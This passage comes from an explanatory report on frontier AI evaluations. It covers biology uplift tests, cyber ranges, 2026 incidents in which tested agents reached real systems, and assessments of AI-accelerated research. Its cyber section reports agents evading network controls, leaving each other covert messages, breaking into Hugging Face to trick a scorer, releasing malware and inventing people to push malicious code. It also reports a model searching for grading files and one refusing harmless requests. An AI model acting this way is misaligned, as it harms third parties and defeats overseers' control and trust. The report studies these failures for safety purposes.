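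Researchers could exchange tasks to find out how much of the disagreement comes from whose times were measured. OpenAI's staff could time themselves on a sample of METR's tasks, and METR's contractors could try a sample of OpenAI's. If the contractors took ten times as long as OpenAI's staff on OpenAI's tasks, most of the gap would come from timing different people. If they took only twice as long, most of it would come from real research tasks being harder for models than METR's tasks of the same length.

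## Biology: from exam questions to a trial in the laboratory

Somebody has to act on a model's answer to a biology question in a laboratory before it helps or harms anyone, whereas a coding agent's output is usually the finished work. Evaluators studying the risk of biological weapons therefore need to know both the extent of a model's knowledge of biology and how much that knowledge helps a person. Much of it is dual-use, meaning it serves vaccine research as well as weapons.

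### The steps between knowledge and harm

Someone who wanted to misuse biology would have to get through several stages, and each kind of test reaches only some of them.

| Stage | Tests that reach it |
|---|---|
| Knowing the science and diagnosing failed experiments | Question sets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test |
| Turning a goal into a workable written plan | The UK AI Security Institute's long-form tasks and protocol-writing study |
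| Doing design work on a computer | Agent tasks, such as the institute's plasmid task |
| Carrying out laboratory work by hand | The trial by Hong and colleagues, with harmless materials |
| Obtaining materials and a laboratory, and joining all the steps | None of these |
| Producing and using a weapon | None of these |

A model that is excellent at the early stages may add little risk if people still fail at the later ones. It may add more if the user already has laboratory skills and lacks only a piece of advice. So the risk implied by a test result depends on who is using the model.

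### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure the practical knowledge that virologists pick up from colleagues more than from textbooks. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how it recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research experience, and nearly six years on average. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

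Other virologists reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped the ones that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio also excluded a small amount of material it considered too hazardous, so the test doesn't cover the most dangerous knowledge directly.

To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to the areas they considered their own specialities. They averaged 22.1%. These are some of the models' scores from 2025:

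| Model | Score on the whole test | Share of virologists it outperformed on their own questions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. Models had therefore been better than most experts at these questions for about a year before anyone measured it.

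#### Why the experts scored so low

A score of 22% seems very low for people answering questions about their own speciality. Part of the explanation is the marking. In the format that SecureBio recommends, each question has between four and ten statements, and the answer gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is:

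0.74⁵ ≈ 22%

A model that judged each statement correctly 85% of the time would score about 44%. So o3 could score twice as high as the experts while being only 11 percentage points more accurate on each statement, in which case "twice as good as a virologist" would be a poor description.

The experts also worked alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which uses question sets in the same format, reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. In practice, virologists ask colleagues all the time. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls doing so throughout his doctorate. SecureBio thinks the models do well because they have absorbed the experience of many specialists, while each virologist has only their own. A group of three virologists might do much better than 22%. For misuse,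 though, the lone expert is a reasonable comparison, because someone planning an attack can't easily ask others for help.

The answer key is what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio noticed some questions on which models consistently gave a different answer. As with Humanity's Last Exam, it is hard to tell which answer is right when the model's knowledge may exceed the reviewers'.

#### Scores since 2025

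More recently, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared the company's open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others on several of SecureBio's tests. For the VCT, it used the 107 text-only questions from a revised version that SecureBio released in July 2026.

| Test | Questions used | Expert comparison | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, revised, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
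| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

SecureBio says the expert figure for the last three tests is above the typical expert's score. Unlike the other tests, World-Class Biology has models write free-form answers about research problems, and a panel of three models marks them with an expert's rubric.

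We can't directly compare GLM-5.2's 56.4% with o3's 43.8%, because SecureBio had revised the questions and o3 also had to interpret images. With 107 questions, the standard error is about 5 points, so the order of leading models such as GLM-5.2 and Beam, which scored 52%, is uncertain too. But the lead of these models, which anyone can download, over the experts is far too large to be chance.

In the recorded talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher says that models have nearly saturated many biology tests. The scores above are well below 100%, but ambiguous questions could make a perfect score unattainable. All 13 models beat the expert baseline on the pathogen test, the lowest with 48.3%, so knowing that a new model also beats it adds almost nothing to an assessment of that model's risk.

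Some of Reflection AI's tests go beyond questions. In one, an agent designs pieces of DNA that would join into a target sequence, and a program checks the result. Eleven of the 13 models solved all ten tasks at least once in three attempts. But nobody made the DNA, so we don't know from these results whether the designs would work in a laboratory. Reflection AI also found that Beam sometimes searched the test environment for files about grading. Beam found nothing useful, but if the test had been set up less carefully, it could have received credit for copying an answer.

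### From answers to written plans

An experiment needs a whole plan, with the steps in the right order. The UK AI Security Institute designed long-form tasks to test whether a model can write one. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explain the method with a harmless example, in which the model must give instructions for making petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the modification spread through pollen. A perfect answer would take an expert several hours to write.

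Experts write a rubric with scores from 0 to 10. To get a score, an answer must meet the requirements for that score and every lower one. A plan counts as feasible if it scores 5 or more, and a lower score means it lacks something essential and would fail. A model applies the rubric ten times to each answer, and the institute takes the median score.

This strict scoring can hide differences between plans. Two plans that lack the same essential item might both get 2, even if one would otherwise have deserved 3 and the other 8. The institute therefore also gives partial credit of up to four points for each requirement a plan meets, whatever else is missing.

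On the petunia task, the automatic grader rated 86% of the plans by OpenAI's o1-preview and 61% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet as feasible. Experts then marked a small sample of the plans rated feasible and downgraded more than 70% of that sample. If the same proportion applied to all of o1-preview's plans rated feasible, and each downgrade lowered a plan's score below 5, making it infeasible, only about a quarter of its plans would have been feasible.

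Many of the downgrades occurred because the rubric required the plan to name a particular component and the grader accepted a generic one. The experts followed the rubric strictly, so the question is whether the requirement was sensible. A skilled biologist might easily fill in the missing name, but a beginner might get stuck. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the grader, including that it sometimes credits information that isn't in the answer and can't check facts. It also marks down valid approaches that the rubric's writers didn't anticipate, so its scores can be too low as well as too high.

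The UK AI Security Institute has since used long-form tasks for dual-use procedures. It first saw models write feasible protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) in late 2024. Its staff then confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. This is stronger evidence than a rubric score, but the institute tested only selected protocols, so we don't know what share would work.

Models also beat experts at diagnosing problems with experiments. The institute reports that the best ones scored almost 90% higher in relative terms than its experts, who got 44% in biology, which implies a score of about 83%. Another set of questions simulates a beginner sending a photograph of something that has gone wrong. Until recently the models' advice was much worse than a PhD student's, but in mid-2025 models outperformed experts for the first time. This set is closer to novice misuse than the VCT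 is, because only a trained virologist would think to ask the VCT's questions.

#### What 4.7 times the odds means

The 4.7-fold increase in odds from the institute's protocol-writing study is not a 4.7-fold increase in probability. The effect in percentage points depends on how many people succeed without a model:

| Success with the internet only | Success at 4.7 times the odds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
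| 10% | 34% |
| 40% | 76% |

The effect is large in every row, but language models are best at writing text. Someone could hand in a model's protocol without understanding it, and would discover how little they understood only when they tried to follow it. Pencharz and colleagues also note that their own tasks involve none of the trial and error that laboratory work requires.

### A trial with 153 novices

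Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how access to AI models affects novices' performance when they do laboratory work themselves. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests.

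The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

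The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table gives the success rate with models divided by the rate without, so a ratio above 1 means that people with models succeeded more often.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
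|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Measuring liquids | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these results rules out chance. The clearest sign of a benefit is in growing cells, where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

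#### Why nine completions settle so little

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, which would have meant around 45 completions in total. They got nine. With so few, a slightly different result for a handful of people would have changed the conclusion:

| Completions with models | Completions without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.28 |
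| 4 (actual) | 5 (actual) | 0.79 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.30 |

Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so we can't conclude from its figures that models make no difference or are a hindrance.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main outcome by coincidence.) The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that language models help at all. The result is compatible with no effect and with a success rate two and a half times as high, but it makes a fivefold increase very unlikely for these participants and these models.

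The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because the planned one had so little data. It also averages over tasks on which the models may have been unequally useful. The models gave participants clear step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got wrong the exact sequences and materials needed for assembling DNA. Participants with models requested materials sooner than those without, but were no quicker to request the right ones. An average of 1.42 could combine real help with procedures and little or no help with design. Models that handle sequences better might improve the result for DNA assembly.

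The participants' partial progress also provides some evidence. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them. More of these people might have finished if the trial had been longer. But models may also get people past the easy early steps and leave them stuck at the same hard ones.

### Why good exam scores helped so little

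The models in the trial included o3, which had outperformed 94% of virologists on the VCT. Yet the novices who used these models finished the central tasks no more often than the other novices. Hong and colleagues suggest this is partly because experts wrote the exam questions in technical language, with the relevant facts already picked out. A novice may not know which facts matter, how to describe them, or whether the model's answer is wrong, so a model that advises virologists very well can be much less useful to a beginner.

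Physical skill matters too. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video shows what healthy cells and careful handling look like. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of them never uploaded an image, although many laboratory problems are visual. Yet people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. In the UK AI Security Institute's own laboratory studies, however, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Both results are weak evidence because people choose how much to use a model, and both keen and struggling participants may ask more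 questions.

Some features of the trial make success look easier than it would be for someone acting alone. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not require participants to combine them into one continuous project. But a real attempt could be easier in other ways, because an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study outside fixed hours, get help from other people and use specialised software. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

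### Results that arrive after the models have changed

The trial ended on 22 August 2025. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and most of their work relied on earlier models. By the time the paper came out on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. No comparable public trial with models from 2026 seems to have appeared since.

Some delay is unavoidable because cells take days to grow and beginners need weeks to learn. Question sets avoid this delay but test only the first stage between knowledge and harm. The tests closest to real misuse are the slowest, so developers have to make decisions about new models when their direct evidence is about older ones.

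That evidence keeps some of its value when a new model comes out. The need for manual skill, for example, hardly depends on which model gives the advice. But the errors in DNA sequences were failures of particular models, and later models may make them less often. To estimate the effect of a 2026 model, we'd have to guess how much of the novices' difficulty came from each source, because the trial wasn't designed to measure that.

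### How developers turn scores into decisions

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In 2026 it judged that one of its models had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2.

The tests in this section are much better suited to the first judgment than to the second. The VCT covers methods that virologists already use, and the protocol tasks have rubrics based on procedures that experts know. Doing well on them is evidence that a model could help with something people have done before. A test of help with a novel weapon can't have the same kind of answer key, and nobody should try to validate one in a laboratory. World-Class Biology comes a little closer because it tests reasoning about research results, but experts have also worked out the answers to its questions. A developer that wants to rule out CB-2 therefore has to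 rely more on specialists' opinions of what a model would add to their own work, which are harder for outsiders to check than a score.

Reflection AI uses a different standard. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", although Beam beat the expert figure on the revised VCT by about 31 points. "Limited" means that Beam doesn't materially increase the danger compared with similar open-weight models. This standard is reasonable for a single release, because someone who can't download Beam can download GLM-5.2. But if every developer compares its model with its competitors' latest ones, each release can count as a small step while the total risk grows a lot. A comparison with the internet alone, as in the trial, would avoid this problem.

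### The case for precaution and the case against alarm

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) argues that developers should act on the exam results without waiting for proof of harm. It says that, until now, only a few hundred people from the top virology programmes have had the skills to make a biological weapon, and they have not wanted to. If models give hundreds of millions of people those skills, it argues, the probability that somebody uses them rises "by orders of magnitude".

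This argument is weakest in assuming that access to a model amounts to having the skills. Only four of the 77 novices with models completed even a simplified version of the central tasks, and a slightly larger share of those without models did. If a model raised the success rate of each attempt by 42% and the same number of people tried, successes would also rise by 42%. For successes to increase a hundredfold, models would have to lead far more people to try, or help trained people much more than they helped these novices.

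The argument about timing is stronger. AI Frontiers points out that safeguards can take months to build, because developers have to decide which questions a model should refuse, create training data and test the filters. A developer that waited for a clear result from a laboratory trial would need those months after the trial, while the model was already in use. Releasing an open-weight model is also irreversible. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and that the developer can't patch copies that others have downloaded.

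Safeguards on other models seem to work to some extent. The institute has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested, but for biological misuse, experts needed 10 minutes to do so on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. A novice would probably need far longer.

Most people who ask about viruses have good reasons, and precautions make models less useful to them. In Reflection AI's own safety test, which covers many kinds of harm, Beam refused or redirected 89% of harmful requests but also declined to answer nearly one in five harmless ones. To reduce this problem, AI Frontiers proposes blocking detailed help with the most dangerous pathogens by default and letting vetted researchers apply to have the block removed. This seems a sensible response to the current evidence, because it requires only that models might help a few people a good deal,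 even if they don't turn beginners into virologists.

Those few people most likely have some training, and the evidence about them is the thinnest. The VCT covers problems that working scientists get stuck on, while participants in the trial often got stuck much earlier. A trial of people with a year or two of laboratory experience would address this gap. It would also need fewer participants to detect an effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, researchers would need about 250 people in each group if 6.6% succeed without a model, but about 30 if 30% do.

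## Cyberattack evaluations: from single exercises to simulated networks

Cyberattacks don't require a laboratory, so evaluators can let a model carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Unlike exam questions, these tests can lead to a model acting against real computer systems. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models under test had done so.

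### From single exercises to whole attacks

The usual test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". AISI's exercises range from ones easy enough for a data analyst to ones that require ten years' experience in security. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level exercise. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded at expert-level exercises 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

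Such a score doesn't show that a model could attack a company. An intruder who wants a company's data has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach the right database, and each stage depends on the ones before it. To test this, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks in which many steps must succeed in order.

Small failure rates matter much more in a long series. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attack, its chance of completing 32 steps is *p*³²:

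| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Going from 95% to 99% would barely change the score on a test of single exercises, but it would nearly quadruple the completion rate here. Completion rates on real ranges are higher than this formula predicts, because a model that fails at a step can try something else.

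Ranges seem to measure something that short exercises don't. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short exercises but made less progress on a range than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the exercises but only Opus 4.5 on the ranges. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or is bad at long projects.

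### Ten attempts at The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, so a model can get credit for partial progress. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An attempt of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.6.

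Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives later results for a newer version of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The intervals in this table use the Wilson method, which suits small samples:

| Model | Completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
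| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

The intervals overlap a lot. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and completed nine attempts between them, they would split 6–3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version is probably better, because it also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. But the results don't show that it is twice as good. The ranking of GPT-5.5 is even less certain, because Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave it two completions and AISI's later post gives three.

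Evaluators would need more attempts, about 42 with each version, to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. At $85 an attempt, that would cost less than $4,000 per version, though newer models may cost more.

Even one completion in ten attempts shows that a model can carry out the attack. This is often what matters for risk, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 10% success rate gives a 65% chance. Opus 4.6 never completed the attack, but its true success rate could still be as high as 28%.

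The average number of steps completed also gives some idea of where models get stuck. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. If every step had been equally likely to end an attempt, a model that finished 30% of the time would have averaged only about 12 steps in its failures. Mythos Preview therefore seems to have completed the early steps fairly reliably and stalled at a few hard ones.

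### A network with nobody defending it

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Defenders could make a large difference. If they had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps, a model that would otherwise finish 60% of the time would finish only about 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.95³²). This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the chance of detection, and a model that knew someone was watching might act more carefully. The limit of 100 million tokens, on the other hand, makes models look weaker. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so an attacker with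 a larger budget could probably get more out of it.

A failure on a range can also be misleading. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Its failure was therefore no evidence about its ability to attack the industrial part.

Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in various targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests on a simulated network without defenders would not distinguish improvement at breaking in from improvement at avoiding detection.

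### Why AISI revised its trend

AISI also estimates how fast models' cyber ability is growing, using METR's idea of a time horizon: the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI has timed experts on more than a third of its short tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate.

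In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described as an upper bound. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. These rates would multiply the horizon by 2.8 and 5.9 a year, respectively. Newer models had improved faster, but some of the revision may come from the change of period. The *Trends Report* tracked progress from early 2023, while AISI calculated the later figure only from late 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared.

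The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software results.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon would take about 23 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview just over six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5, and Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time, so this comparison exaggerates the jump, but the jump is still large. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

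The short tasks can't settle the question, because the longest takes only 12 hours and the best models hardly ever fail. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on the ranges, because without the limit models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The trend therefore shows how models perform under a restriction that a serious attacker wouldn't accept.

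### When tests reached real systems

AISI wants harder and more realistic tests for this reason. The incidents of 2026 showed what realism can cost:

| Who ran the test | Internet access | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got around the controls | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and an OpenAI alert followed three days later |
| Irregular, on Anthropic's models | Left open by mistake | Anthropic reviewed old test records |
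| Irregular, on OpenAI's models | Left open by mistake | Irregular notified OpenAI |
| AISI | Deliberately open | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers |

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, came from a test in which OpenAI meant to keep its agents offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents exploited an internal service for installing software, using it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data.

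Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on an inquiry for METR, for which they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Many already had the right flag and had no need to trick the program, because according to OpenAI, it didn't make the further check that they were trying to get past.

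METR took no payment for the inquiry, but its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards had worked or how far the intrusion went. Outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI for answers to those questions. OpenAI says it validated its findings with advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike.

OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the security team rebuilt the software service after an outage without understanding what the message board meant. The tests resumed, and agents had a new board within days.

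#### Anthropic's search of its records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. Irregular had built the test environment, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left it connected to the internet, although the prompt told the models they were offline. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

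Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Checking a random 1% of the runs would have had a 94% chance of missing all six. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for even longer because its first search had missed the records. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

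Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and admits that it relied too much on what the models had written about their beliefs.

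#### AISI's own incident

AISI had connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are hard to interpret because some agents left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

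In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone paying attention. Its staff contained the activity three days after it began, within about an hour of the alert.

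### Broken tasks can now do harm

In each incident, some of the models had a task that they could not, or seemingly could not, complete as intended. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of Anthropic's models could not reach their fictional target. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules.

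A faulty task in a cyber test can push a persistent agent towards targets that nobody meant it to attack, whereas one in SWE-bench or Humanity's Last Exam only makes a score wrong. Faulty tasks don't fully explain why agents break the rules, since some of AISI's agents did so even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The testers had also switched off protections. Evaluators have to do this to find out what a model can do, because filters that block dangerous requests can hide its ability. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. That is reassuring about the product, but it doesn't measure what the models can do without those protections.

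### What the testers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its search. By the end of August, it had restarted both internal and external evaluations under new rules, set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Tests run offline by default, and testers check the isolation before each evaluation. They also have to confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts must state what is off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a description of the environment, which may be false. A monitor watches each run and can end it.

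OpenAI paused some of its training for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tightened its controls. It began to require monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a statement on the incidents at AISI and Irregular, it also promised to review how outside groups test its models (OpenAI, 2026).

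AISI now requires a reason for every decision to give agents internet access, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. These changes are sensible, but monitors can miss incidents. When Anthropic tried one new type of monitor, itself an AI model, on the old records, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's live blocking monitors, however, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

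### How much realism is worth the risk

If developers stopped running these tests, they would know less about their models' capabilities and have less reason to take precautions. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, partly because of internal evaluations from the previous few days.

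Attackers have internet access, so an agent tested without it may fail for a reason that wouldn't stop a criminal, such as being unable to look up documentation or fetch a tool. But connecting a test to the internet burdens people who never agreed to take part, such as the maintainer who had to judge whether a stranger's code was safe. It can also make the measurement less reliable, because agents may find the answers online or pick up what earlier agents left behind. Ten attempts would then no longer be independent. If that happened in The Last Ones, the intervals for it would be wrong.

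A test range may be only partly isolated from the internet, by design or by mistake. OpenAI gave its agents an internal service that could fetch software for them, and the agents escaped through it. Anthropic thought its tests were offline when they weren't. A safer arrangement is to copy the necessary tools into the range beforehand and leave no outside connection except the one to the model. This takes some preparation, and the test can't show whether an agent would have found a tool that nobody thought to include.

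Isolated tests are less useful for predicting how a model would behave if it reached the real internet. Anthropic rebuilt parts of its incidents as simulations. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so they might do so less often on a real network. Evaluators can't settle this by connecting the models to real targets, because they would learn that a model acts harmfully only after it had done real harm.

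Evaluators can add much of the realism missing from tests of ability without an internet connection. The largest gap in The Last Ones is that no one defends the network, and evaluators can put defenders, alarms and security software inside a sealed range. AISI was planning to do this before the incidents.

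## AI research at Anthropic: two assessments of one risk threshold

Evaluators can't simulate an AI company the way they simulate a network for a model to attack, so they need a developer's own records to measure how much AI speeds up AI development. The developer decides who sees those records. In 2026, Anthropic and METR both used Anthropic's records to judge whether the company had reached one of its capability thresholds, and they disagreed.

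### What "twice as fast" means

Luisa Rodriguez explains in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast that Anthropic set the threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The worry is a feedback loop in which AI does more of the research, the next model arrives sooner and does more still, and the company has less time to check each model before it helps build another.

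If progress accelerated twofold, a company whose models used to gain 10 points a year on some index would now see them gain 20. The models would be only 5 points ahead of the old trend after six months, but 20 points ahead after two years. Precautions would also have less time to take effect, because what used to be a year of progress would happen during a six-month security project.

The result also depends on the baseline. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic compared the pace of its research with the pace it would have without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compares the company's current progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The two comparisons give the same answer only if AI hardly helped in the earlier period and nothing else has changed since.

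### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has drawn on benchmarks, staff surveys and records of its own work. Its benchmark measure is AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company fits two straight lines to its models' scores, one before and one after a possible change of pace. Dividing the second slope by the first gives the acceleration. Anthropic also tracks the share of its research that Claude does from start to finish. Rodriguez reports that this share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising.

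The surveys are harder to interpret. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

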